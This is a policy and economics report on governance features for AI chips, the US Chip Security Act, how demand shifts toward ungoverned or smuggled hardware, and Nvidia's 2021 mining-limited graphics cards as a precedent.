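# Demand for ungoverned hardware when AI chips gain governance features

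## Governance features on AI chips and the worry about ungoverned alternatives

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and data centres install them by the thousand. Since 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful of these chips to China and certain other countries. Licensing works well enough up to the point of sale, but after that the exporting government depends on paperwork, and a server that a reseller in a third country secretly ships onward leaves few traces.

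Governments and researchers have therefore proposed moving part of the enforcement into the chip. A governance feature is anything built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) that reports or restricts where or how someone uses the chip. Chips with such a feature are governed, and chips without one are ungoverned. As long as both kinds exist, buyers with something to hide have a reason to want ungoverned chips. Critics fear that these buyers will buy ungoverned chips instead, and some fear that honest buyers will do the same.

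### What the features do

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. In the best-known method, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. (In practice it is nearer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed.) An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a distant chip reply sooner, so a slow reply, or none at all, is only a reason to investigate further. To fake a quick reply, a smuggler would have to extract the key and install it in another device near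 the landmark, which is hard if the chip protects its keys well.

Other proposals would restrict chips as well as monitor them. Under an expiring licence, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid permission, a short file signed by the maker or a regulator. The permission lapses after a set time or a set amount of computation, and the chip then slows down or stops until it receives a new one. This is in effect a kill switch (a means of disabling a chip remotely) that works without anyone sending a command. A smuggled chip would work until its permission lapsed, and its new owner would be unable to get a renewal.

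Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a remote party what firmware and software it is running. A protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of that code, signs it with a built-in key and sends it to a verifier, who compares it with a list of approved versions. Attestation does not restrict anything by itself, and its main use here is to support the other governance features. For example, a location check is unreliable if the chip's owner could have replaced the firmware that responds to it.

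A performance cap deliberately limits a chip's speed, either on all work or on one kind of work. Nvidia has sold both types: graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, and weaker versions of its data-centre chips for the Chinese market.

These features differ in whom they burden. A location check greatly reduces a chip's value to an evasion-minded buyer, meaning one whose intended use the feature exposes or prevents. It has little effect on an ordinary buyer, whose chips are where they should be and who bears only a minor cost or worry. A cap on all work slows both buyers' chips equally.

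### Where ungoverned chips come from

A buyer who wants to avoid governed chips has three sources of supply, one of which is chips already sold. A rule on new chips normally doesn't apply to them, so their owners can keep using them or, if the rule allows, resell them. These older chips fall further behind new models each year.

Another ungoverned alternative is chips from makers the rule doesn't cover, above all Huawei, which designs China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites an estimate that American AI chips are about five times more powerful than Huawei's best and will be seventeen times more powerful by 2027. If those figures are roughly right, a buyer who switches to Huawei gives up a lot of performance, but can recover part of the loss by running more chips and paying for more electricity.

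The remaining source of ungoverned chips is smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Smuggled chips are ungoverned today, but in a few years they might not be, because new chips would still have their location feature after crossing the border. The buyer would have to disable the feature or keep the chip off any network that reaches a landmark. Location verification therefore affects smuggling the most, and the buyers it deters could turn to older or foreign chips.

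Renting computing time is another way around the controls, and it needs no ungoverned hardware. If a Chinese company rents time in a data centre in another country, the chips are where their owner says they are, so a location check would not flag them.

### The Chip Security Act

The attempt to require such features that has advanced furthest is the Chip Security Act, an American bill that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced in May 2025. The Senate version published by the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip. Later drafts are much looser. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a revised text offered on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill, would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms,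 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them.

The revised text covers products in the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. It does not cover central processing units, network switches or any chip inside the United States.

The bill's duty would apply when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, which in export law means a change of user or use. A server that arrived in Malaysia in 2024 would be exempt while it stays with the same company for the same purpose, but the duty would apply if that company sold it to a neighbour. The bill therefore exempts existing chips (an arrangement known as grandfathering) until their first lawful resale abroad. It would also let the Commerce Department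 verify the ownership and location of chips already exported and keep a register of them. The wording seems broad enough to include chips exported before the act, though inspecting old chips would not add a governance feature to them. Because the duty would start up to a year after enactment, buyers abroad could have as long as a year to stock up.

Commerce would choose among several ways of complying:

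- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, in which an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, confirms that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location checks through a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

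"Attestation" here means a company's sworn account of its inventory, not cryptographic attestation. The Commerce Department could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, but it could not interpret the act as directing it to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

Of the mechanisms on the list, only pings put a governance feature in the chip. If Commerce settled on audits and attestations, a chip sold in Singapore would be physically unchanged but subject to inspection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the text calls for "periodic" audits, and that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating hardware before they arrive. The criticism is fair, and it implies that an evader who can pass a predictable audit has no reason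 to pay extra for an ungoverned chip. Mechanisms that are easy to evade therefore catch fewer buyers but also drive fewer of them to ungoverned hardware.

The text is milder on kill switches than its supporters suggest. Under one clause, nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). But the clause doesn't ban Commerce from requiring one, and a neighbouring clause preserves all the enforcement authority Commerce holds under other laws. The text therefore doesn't guarantee foreign customers who fear a future kill switch that Commerce will never ask for one.

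The draft also reflects the worry about alternatives. Commerce would have to assess every year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. It could waive the requirements if it found that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they run against national security interests, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rule being available in sufficient volume. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver would be hard to use because Commerce must meet all of these conditions. From the second year, Commerce would also have to estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale. That figure matters to the market for smuggled chips, since a governed chip differs little from an ungoverned one if its governance feature is cheap to remove.

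The Chip Security Act has moved quickly in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, online bill tracker). By mid-July, the Senate was set to add the bill and two others to its own defence bill, and the Chinese embassy had objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Politico described this as his first signal of support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

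As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package, and its final text was still to come. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but that Nvidia lobbied a year earlier, with White House backing, to strip a similar export measure from it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

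One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would directly affect demand for smuggled chips. It would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Those chips are a generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows to be sold there case by case. The bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. If both acts pass, Chinese buyers would have no lawful way to buy Blackwell chips at the same time as smuggled ones became easier to trace.

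### The claim and the reply

Two trade associations have led the opposition: the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies. They warn that mandatory features would lead foreign customers to lose trust in American chips and turn to alternatives. Nvidia made a similar argument in a 2025 post against backdoors and kill switches.

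In March 2026 the semiconductor association also called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises. Foster said Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account relies on Foster's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. But it fits Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

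If Nvidia can add tracking cheaply, ordinary buyers have little reason to fear higher prices or slower chips. But that won't reassure customers who distrust the American government, because they will dislike a tracker that works at least as much as one that fails.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the trust argument on security grounds. It argues that location verification would create new weaknesses in the chips, with effects that could spread to allied countries that depend on American technology. The concern is reasonable for any component that answers messages from outside. It applies most strongly to a bill that requires location verification on every chip, as the 2025 draft did. Under Huizenga's revised text, Commerce could choose audits instead, and it would have to give priority to confidentiality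 and cybersecurity risks when it later considered stronger mechanisms.

Supporters reply that the burden is small and that the bill bars kill switches, though the second claim overstates the clause. To show that the burden is small, they can cite the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate of the committee's version. The office expects Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at $12 million through 2031, and puts the cost of the bill's mandates on private companies below the legal reporting threshold of $214 million a year. But the private-sector figure covers only requests for information to companies that need no export licence. Advanced AI chips already require a licence, and the law on mandates does not count conditions attached to a licence, so the figure leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms. The estimate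 supports the claim that the bill would cost the government little, but it does not measure the cost to chipmakers or their customers.

Much of the argument conflates two claims that need separate evidence. The narrower claim is that buyers who want to evade governance will turn away from governed chips. This is close to true by definition, since a feature that works makes the chip worth less to them. Those who cannot get an ungoverned chip have to change their plans or do without. Losing these buyers is not necessarily a policy failure. That depends on how many of them find a substitute, how good it is, and how much more they pay for it.

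The broad claim is that ordinary buyers would leave too. A German bank or a Gulf cloud company with no thought of smuggling, for example, would rather not own hardware that reports to a foreign power. Trade associations make this claim, and it is the more damaging one if true, because makers outside the rule would gain sales and any feature would cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

If only evaders stop buying governed chips, prices for older and smuggled chips should rise while sales of governed chips hold steady. If ordinary buyers stop too, sales of governed chips should fall even in countries with little or no smuggling, and foreign makers should gain customers there.

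## The economics of who switches and what the premium means

In debates about governed chips, "adverse selection" usually means that evaders leave the governed market while honest buyers stay. Economists use the term more narrowly, for a market in which one side has information the other lacks, and this worsens the mix of goods or buyers. Adverse selection in this strict sense can destroy a market, whereas the departure of evaders only splits it into governed and ungoverned parts.

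### Hidden quality and open sorting

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the classic account of the strict sense, using second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which makes owners of good ones reluctant to sell.

In Akerlof's model, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But only owners know the quality of their cars. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the better of the remaining cars leave the market,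 and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold. If neither side knew the quality of a particular car, trade would go ahead.

Economists took the term "adverse selection" from insurance, where sellers face the same problem. As the price of health insurance rises, the people who keep buying it are increasingly those who expect to need it. The average customer is then sicker, and in the extreme case no price covers the insurer's costs.

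Little of this applies to governed chips. Buyers know which chips have the feature, and although they can hide their intentions, those intentions don't change what a chip costs to make. A sick customer costs an insurer money, but a smuggler who pays $30,000 for a chip brings its maker as much revenue as a bank does, unless the sale leads to a prosecution. When evaders leave, governed chips become neither worse nor more expensive for the remaining buyers, so no spiral begins. Buyers sort themselves by how much the feature burdens them.

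A cap on all work would not sort buyers this way. If it lowered a chip's value by $6,000 for every buyer, evaders would have no reason to outbid anyone else for uncapped chips, and those chips would go to a cross-section of buyers.

Akerlof's problem arises in the grey market. A buyer of a smuggled chip whose seller has disabled the location feature cannot tell whether the workaround will survive the next firmware update, or how hard the previous owner ran the chip. Such doubts lower what buyers will pay. The discount need not be large for ordinary used chips. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe running a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a chip released in 2018, for a year. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents they logged, and only one incident was a graphics processor failure. But they had stress-tested the chips first and thrown out the weak ones, which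 a smuggler's customer may have no chance to do.

### Damaged goods

A closer parallel is the "damaged good", a product that its maker deliberately weakens in order to charge different customers different prices. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) named the practice in *Damaged Goods*. The best-known example is a laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990, which was half as fast as a more expensive model. According to University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), an American computer magazine found that the much cheaper printer differed only in having a few extra chips that slowed it down. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives another example, a DVD player on which Sharp hid one of the controls.

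It made sense for IBM to spend money on slowing down a printer, because cutting the price of the fast one would also have reduced what offices willing to pay full price paid. The slow printer attracted small customers without tempting large ones. Deneckere and McAfee note that the result may be a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. Small customers get a printer they could not otherwise afford, IBM earns something from them, and large customers are no worse off as long as the price of the fast printer does not rise.

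Nvidia's mining-limited graphics cards come close to this pattern, since the company chose the limit itself to keep two groups of customers apart. IBM sold both printers and collected the higher price on the good one. When the law requires a governance feature, however, the chipmaker sells only the governed version, and other sellers collect whatever extra the evaders pay for ungoverned chips.

### A worked example

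Suppose 10,500 buyers each want one chip. Governed chips cost $30,000 and are plentiful, and ungoverned chips do the same work. Of these buyers, 10,000 are ordinary and would each pay $300 to avoid the governance feature. The other 500 are evasion-minded, and for them the feature reduces the chip's value by between $0 and $20,000. These losses are spread evenly, so if the 500 are ranked by loss, each loses $40 more than the one before.

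Suppose first that only 200 ungoverned chips exist. They go to the 200 evaders with the most to lose. Among these, the one with the least to lose is the marginal buyer, who loses $12,000 from the feature and so will pay up to $42,000 for a chip without it. This sets the price for everyone, because at a higher price some of the chips would stay unsold, and at a lower price more than 200 people would want one. The premium is therefore $12,000, or 40%. It does not show how much more other buyers would have paid, such as the evader who loses $20,000 and would have paid up to $50,000. Displacement, the share of evasion-minded buyers who end up with ungoverned chips, is 200 out of 500, or 40%. The other 300 buy governed chips and bear the loss.

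This calculation assumes that every evader would rather have a governed chip than none. An evader who values an ungoverned chip at $35,000 and a governed one at much less than $30,000 will pay a premium of at most $5,000, however much the governance feature lowers the chip's value to them. If many evaders are like this, the premium will be lower than calculated, and some of them will buy no AI chips.

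Now suppose that 2,000 ungoverned chips exist. The evaders cannot use that many, so about 1,500 go to ordinary buyers, who will pay only $300 extra. The marginal buyer is now an ordinary one, and the premium falls to $300, or 1%. Displacement is practically 100%. (Strictly it is 98.5%, because seven or eight evaders lose less than $300 from the feature and don't bother to switch.)

The change also affects how strongly possession of an ungoverned chip indicates evasion. If 200 are in circulation, every owner is an evader, but if 2,000 are, three in four owners are not.

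The supply of ungoverned chips may also respond to the premium. If smugglers can bring in any number of chips at an extra cost of $8,000 each, counting the risk of arrest, they will continue until the premium falls to $8,000 and 300 evaders have a chip. A crackdown that raises the smugglers' cost to $12,000 cuts the number of evaders with a chip to 200. A rising premium can therefore mean that enforcement is working. Old stock gains value at the same time. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, tripled in price in China after a smuggling crackdown in 2026.

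Evaders may also find a way to bypass the feature. Suppose that a free bypass restores 60% of the value each evader loses. The marginal buyer of the 200 ungoverned chips would then lose $4,800 instead of $12,000 by settling for a governed one, so the premium drops to $4,800, or 16%. Displacement is still 40%, but the other 300 evaders get most of what they wanted from governed chips. If the bypass costs $2,000 a chip, the premium is $6,800. Huizenga's draft would require the Commerce Department to estimate defeat costs every year, which would help show which case applies.

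| Ungoverned chips | Bypass | Ordinary buyers would pay | Premium | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | $300 | $12,000 (40%) | 40% |
| 200 | Free, restores 60% | $300 | $4,800 (16%) | 40% |
| 380 | None | $300 | $4,800 (16%) | 76% |
| 2,000 | None | $300 | $300 (1%) | Nearly 100% |
| 2,000 | None | $3,000 | $3,000 (10%) | 85% |

A high premium can be good news for the regulator, because it can mean that the rule binds and that alternatives are so scarce that evaders bid up the price of the few available. A low premium has at least three possible causes: ungoverned chips may be abundant, the feature may be broken, or few buyers may mind it. The rule is failing in the first two cases, and it is harmless and rarely evaded only in the third.

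The premium alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. A 16% premium is consistent with a market that has 200 ungoverned chips and a decent bypass, and also with one that has 380 and no bypass, though displacement is nearly twice as high in the second. The last row of the table assumes that the trade associations' broad claim is true and ordinary buyers distrust the feature enough to pay $3,000 to avoid it. Their demand raises the premium and prices out some evaders, so displacement falls to 85%. Interpreting a premium therefore also requires knowing how many ungoverned chips there are and who buys them.

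A general shortage can also look like a governance premium. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, used H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022) sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, while new ones retailed for $25,000 to $40,000. No governance feature was involved. Buyers paid extra because they could not wait for a new chip. Measuring the effect of a governance feature therefore requires comparing the prices of governed and ungoverned chips that are equally available.

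### When the ungoverned chip is slower or uses more power

An older or foreign chip rarely does the same work as a new governed one, so the buyer has to compare the full cost of getting a job done. A slow ungoverned chip may carry a premium even if it sells for less than a governed one, because its price would be lower still if buyers had no governance features to avoid.

The handicap also limits who switches. Suppose a foreign maker sells unlimited ungoverned chips at $30,000, but each is worth $5,000 less than a governed chip because it is slower and costs more to power. Ordinary buyers won't give up $5,000 of value to avoid a $300 nuisance, and evaders who lose less than $5,000 from the feature will stay with governed chips too. Displacement therefore stops at 75% even though supply is unlimited. Those who do switch get less computing for their money, which an export-control agency would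 count as a partial success.

The size of the handicap depends heavily on the job. Cao and colleagues compared V100s, which sold second-hand for about $60 each in March 2026, with much newer chips for running language models. They measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that these models process. On a small model, V100s were up to six times cheaper than H100s over three years at Chinese electricity prices. On a model about nine times larger, a cluster of 128 V100s produced about 1,500 tokens a second, while eight H100s produced nearly 20,000. Over three years, the larger model cost 12 cents per million tokens on V100s and 8 cents on H100s.

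Electricity accounted for about 7 of those 12 cents, so even free V100s would barely have beaten the H100s. Electricity is a much smaller share of the cost of new equipment. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, an investment firm's estimate for a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, puts five years of electricity at less than a fifth of the purchase price, even at a fairly high 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The A100 did best on the larger model, at 6 cents. For evaders who only want to run models, a chip one or two generations old can therefore be a good substitute, while a much older one may not be worth running even if it is free. The comparison leaves out the servers around the older chips and does not cover training, where slow links between chips hurt more.

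When a data centre cannot get more power, its owner may scrap old chips that still earn enough to pay for their electricity, because chips that do more work per watt would earn more from the same supply. An evader with plenty of cheap power does not have this reason to give up old chips.

### When hoarding pays

If ungoverned chips sell at a premium, some buyers may store them to sell later. Storing chips reduces the current supply, which raises the premium. Selling them later may undermine the rule just when the old stock should be running out.

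Hoarding pays only if next year's price covers this year's price plus interest. The price of an ungoverned chip has two parts, its computing value (what a governed chip that does the same work would cost) and the premium, and only the premium has any reason to rise because of the rule. Write C for the computing value, d for the share of it that the chip loses in a year, r for the interest rate, and P₀ and P₁ for the premium now and a year from now. Holding the chip pays if

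(1 − d)C + P₁ ≥ (1 + r)(C + P₀).

The $42,000 chip in the example has $30,000 of computing value and a $12,000 premium. If the computing value falls 25% a year and interest is 8%, a hoarder who sells after one year must get $45,360 ($42,000 plus 8%) to break even. The computing value will have dropped to $22,500, so the premium must rise from $12,000 to $22,860.

Most of the hurdle comes from ageing. If the chip kept its computing value, as a well-oiled gun more or less keeps its usefulness, a premium of $15,360 would be enough. A chip in storage also earns no rent. A price guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs gives an average rent of $2.82 an hour for an H100 in October 2026. At that rate, a chip running around the clock would bring in about $24,700 a year before power, hosting and idle time. Anyone who expects the premium to rise does better to use the chip while holding it.

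Buying before the rule starts is more attractive because the buyer pays no premium. Under the same assumptions, a chip that costs $30,000 today is worth storing if the premium a year later is at least $9,900. In the example, the premium is $12,000 with a supply of 200 ungoverned chips, which would tempt speculators at first. But every chip they store adds to the later supply, and at about 250 chips the premium falls to $9,900, leaving no profit. Because Huizenga's draft would attach the security duty to resales abroad, a stockpile there would be worth most to companies that planned to use it themselves.

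### How fast accelerators lose value

The 25% figure is an assumption, and the evidence on it has shifted a great deal within a year. Until recently almost no accelerators had governance features, so outside China their resale prices mostly reflect computing value and shortage. (A governance rule would itself prop up the price of old chips, as emission rules do for old cars in what economists call the Gruenspecht effect, but in the formula that support belongs to the premium.)

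In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, accused the big technology companies of overstating how long their chips last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The companies generally spread the cost over five or six years, while Burry expected the chips to be obsolete in two or three, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. If the cost is spread evenly, chips lose 17% to 20% of their purchase price a year on the companies' view and 33% to 50% on Burry's, so a 25% annual decline falls between the two.

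Rents seemed to support Burry at the time. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre CITP, noted that the rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025. It argued that each new generation does so much more work per watt that a data centre short of power would soon lose money by running the old one.

The market turned in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September, though most observers had expected rents to keep falling steeply. By July, Blockworks put the H100 at nearly 80% of its original value after almost four years, a loss of only about 6% a year. Power shortages can also favor old chips, because a site that cannot host the newest racks has good reason to keep its old ones running. The cloud company CoreWeave has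 contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

The newest chips have gained value. The data firm Silicon Data found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was reselling at 158% of its launch price about a year after release, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026). That article is an AI-written news brief with an incorrect percentage elsewhere, but MPAK (2026), in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, also reports B200s selling for more than they did at launch. H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which adds that some analysts attribute the rise to a credit squeeze. If companies are renting because they cannot borrow to buy, rents could keep rising while resale prices fall.

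Over a longer period, prices have behaved more like the assumption. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and found that its price had fallen from $12,000 at launch in 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026, a loss of 84%, or about 27% a year on average. The V100 had lost 99.4% in under eight years. The decline was uneven. On their fitted curve, an A100 keeps about 92% of its price after three years, 42% after five and 16% just before six. Their data start only three or four years after release, so the early part of the curve is extrapolated, but it agrees with the H100's gentle decline.

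Blockworks disagrees about the A100, citing a report that used A100s have kept most of their original value. Differences between versions of the chip may explain some of the gap. Cao and colleagues price a used A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory at $5,800, three times as much as the version with less memory. Memory limits how large a model a chip can hold.

A flat 25% a year is therefore about right as an average over a chip's first six years, too pessimistic for a young chip and too optimistic for an old one. The choice matters a good deal to a hoarder who pays $42,000 for the chip in the example:

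| Change in computing value over the year | Premium needed a year later |
|---|---|
| Down 50% (Burry's two-year life) | $30,360 |
| Down 27% (the A100's average) | $23,460 |
| Down 25% (the assumption) | $22,860 |
| Down 6% (the H100 since 2022) | $17,160 |
| Up 58% (the B200 in its first year) | None |

In a year like the B200's, hoarding ungoverned chips would have been profitable even if the premium had vanished. But a shortage raises the price of governed chips too. An investor who bought a governed chip at $30,000 would have made 58%, while one who paid $42,000 for the ungoverned version would have made 41% if the premium had stayed at $12,000. The premium would have had to rise to almost $19,000 for the ungoverned chip to be the better investment.

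## Nvidia's mining-limited graphics cards, 2021–2022

In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when mining cryptocurrency, while earlier copies without the limit stayed in circulation. Both versions ran games equally fast, so the price gap between them is a fairly clean measure of what buyers would pay to avoid a performance cap on one kind of work. Miners correspond to buyers who want to evade AI chip governance, and gamers to ordinary buyers. Mining was legal in most of the countries where the cards sold, so the premium, unlike the price of a smuggled AI chip, did not include compensation for the risk of arrest.

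### Why miners wanted gaming cards

Ethereum is a computer network that keeps a shared record of transactions in its own currency, Ether. Until September 2022, computers competed to add to that record by guessing a number that would satisfy the network's rules, a process called mining. About every 13 seconds, one machine succeeded and earned new Ether (Wilson, 2022, *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*). Most miners joined pools, which shared the winnings according to each member's hash rate, the number of guesses it made per second. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a high-end gaming card, made about 98 million guesses a second, or 98 megahashes per second (MH/s).

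Ethereum mining consisted almost entirely of fetching scattered data from memory, and gaming cards have very fast memory. In February 2021 an RTX 3090, the top model, could earn about $15 a day (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, so few reached the shops. Miners also valued gaming cards because they could resell them to gamers when mining became unprofitable.

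The research firm JPR estimated that miners bought about 700,000 graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021. That was roughly 25% of all discrete cards sold, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023).

### The limiter

Nvidia announced the mining limit on 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. Wuebbling (2021) explained for the company in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver (the software through which a computer controls it) would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. A driver can easily distinguish mining from a game because the mining calculation is so distinctive. A mistake by Nvidia partly disabled the limit on the first cards, and the company began shipping a revised RTX 3060 in mid-May.

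On 18 May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would ship from late May. These models had originally gone on sale without the limit, so Nvidia's partners marked the new ones "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on the box and in shop listings. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change did not affect cards people had already bought. Nvidia had little choice about this, since owners of old cards could keep using old drivers. New LHR cards prevented this with firmware that would not run with drivers older than the limit.

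The RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti, released in June, had the limit from the start. Only the RTX 3090 did not have it. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, miners wanted the 3090 less because, at a list price of $1,500, it earned them less per dollar than the cheaper cards did.

Nvidia switched to limited cards quickly. In the quarter that ended in early August 2021, they made up over 80% of its shipments of that generation of gaming cards, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. By January 2022, nearly all the desktop cards shipped had the limit.

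Nvidia presented the limit as a way to get more cards to gamers at better prices. Smith adds a commercial motive. After the 2018 cryptocurrency slump, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. Keeping gaming cards away from miners would prevent this from happening again.

### The separate mining cards

Nvidia also offered miners a separate product, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). These cards had no display outputs, so they were useless for ordinary gaming and hard to resell to gamers. Nvidia said that they did not meet its specifications for gaming cards and so did not reduce the supply available to gamers. Selling CMPs alongside mining-limited gaming cards resembles the damaged goods of IBM and Sharp, because each kind of card was deficient for the other group's purpose.

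CMP cards were a poor deal. The fastest of the first four, the 90HX, mined at 86 MH/s and drew 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 mined at 98 MH/s on 224 watts. Smith and Cutress thought the 90HX would make financial sense only at around $600. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) gives its 2021 price as $1,400 to $1,700. That is $16 to $20 per MH/s, about the same as for an unlimited gaming card.

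Nvidia's revenue from CMP cards was $155 million in the quarter that ended in early May 2021, and the company forecast $400 million for the next, according to its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2021). Actual revenue in that next quarter was $266 million, and Nvidia blamed the shortfall on reduced mining profitability. Revenue fell to $105 million and then $24 million in the following two quarters, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. CMP revenue for the fiscal year totaled $550 million, compared with $12.5 billion for gaming.

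Lower profitability cannot fully explain the collapse in mining-card sales, because sales kept collapsing through the autumn, when Ether reached a record price. By then miners could more easily find other cards, including LHR ones, and could later resell them to gamers. Smith and Cutress had expected the mining cards to be the more successful half of Nvidia's plan.

### What miners paid for an unlimited card

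The best direct comparison is the technology site TechSpot's August 2021 analysis of a week of completed eBay sales. Most LHR versions of the RTX 3060 Ti sold for around $850, while unlimited versions sold for at least $1,250, a premium of 47%. The LHR version of the RTX 3080 sold for $1,400 to $1,500 and the unlimited version for $1,800 or more, a premium of at least 20%.

By that time software developers had found a way to raise LHR cards from 50% to about 70% of full mining speed. An unlimited card was therefore about 43% faster than an LHR card with the workaround and twice as fast as one without it. Buyers of the unlimited RTX 3060 Ti were paying 47% more for about 43% more mining speed.

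The 47% premium may be too high. Wilson collected prices from StockX, a resale site that sells only new cards and takes custody of each one before sending it to the buyer. Between June and the start of September 2021, the Founders Edition of the RTX 3060 Ti, which TechSpot counts as unlimited, averaged $1,027 there, and the RTX 3080 Founders Edition averaged $1,661. Compared with TechSpot's prices for LHR cards, these averages imply premiums of about 21% and 15%. The comparison mixes two marketplaces and slightly different periods, but it suggests that careful buyers could get an unlimited card for much less than the eBay price.

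Tom's Hardware put the premium at about 10–20% in its review of November's eBay sales. This was a rule of thumb, as the site did not average the two versions' prices separately. The apparent fall from 47% may therefore be partly due to comparing a few quoted prices with a general impression. The site attributed the premium to miners, who it thought were still making most of the purchases, and it still noted a definite premium in December.

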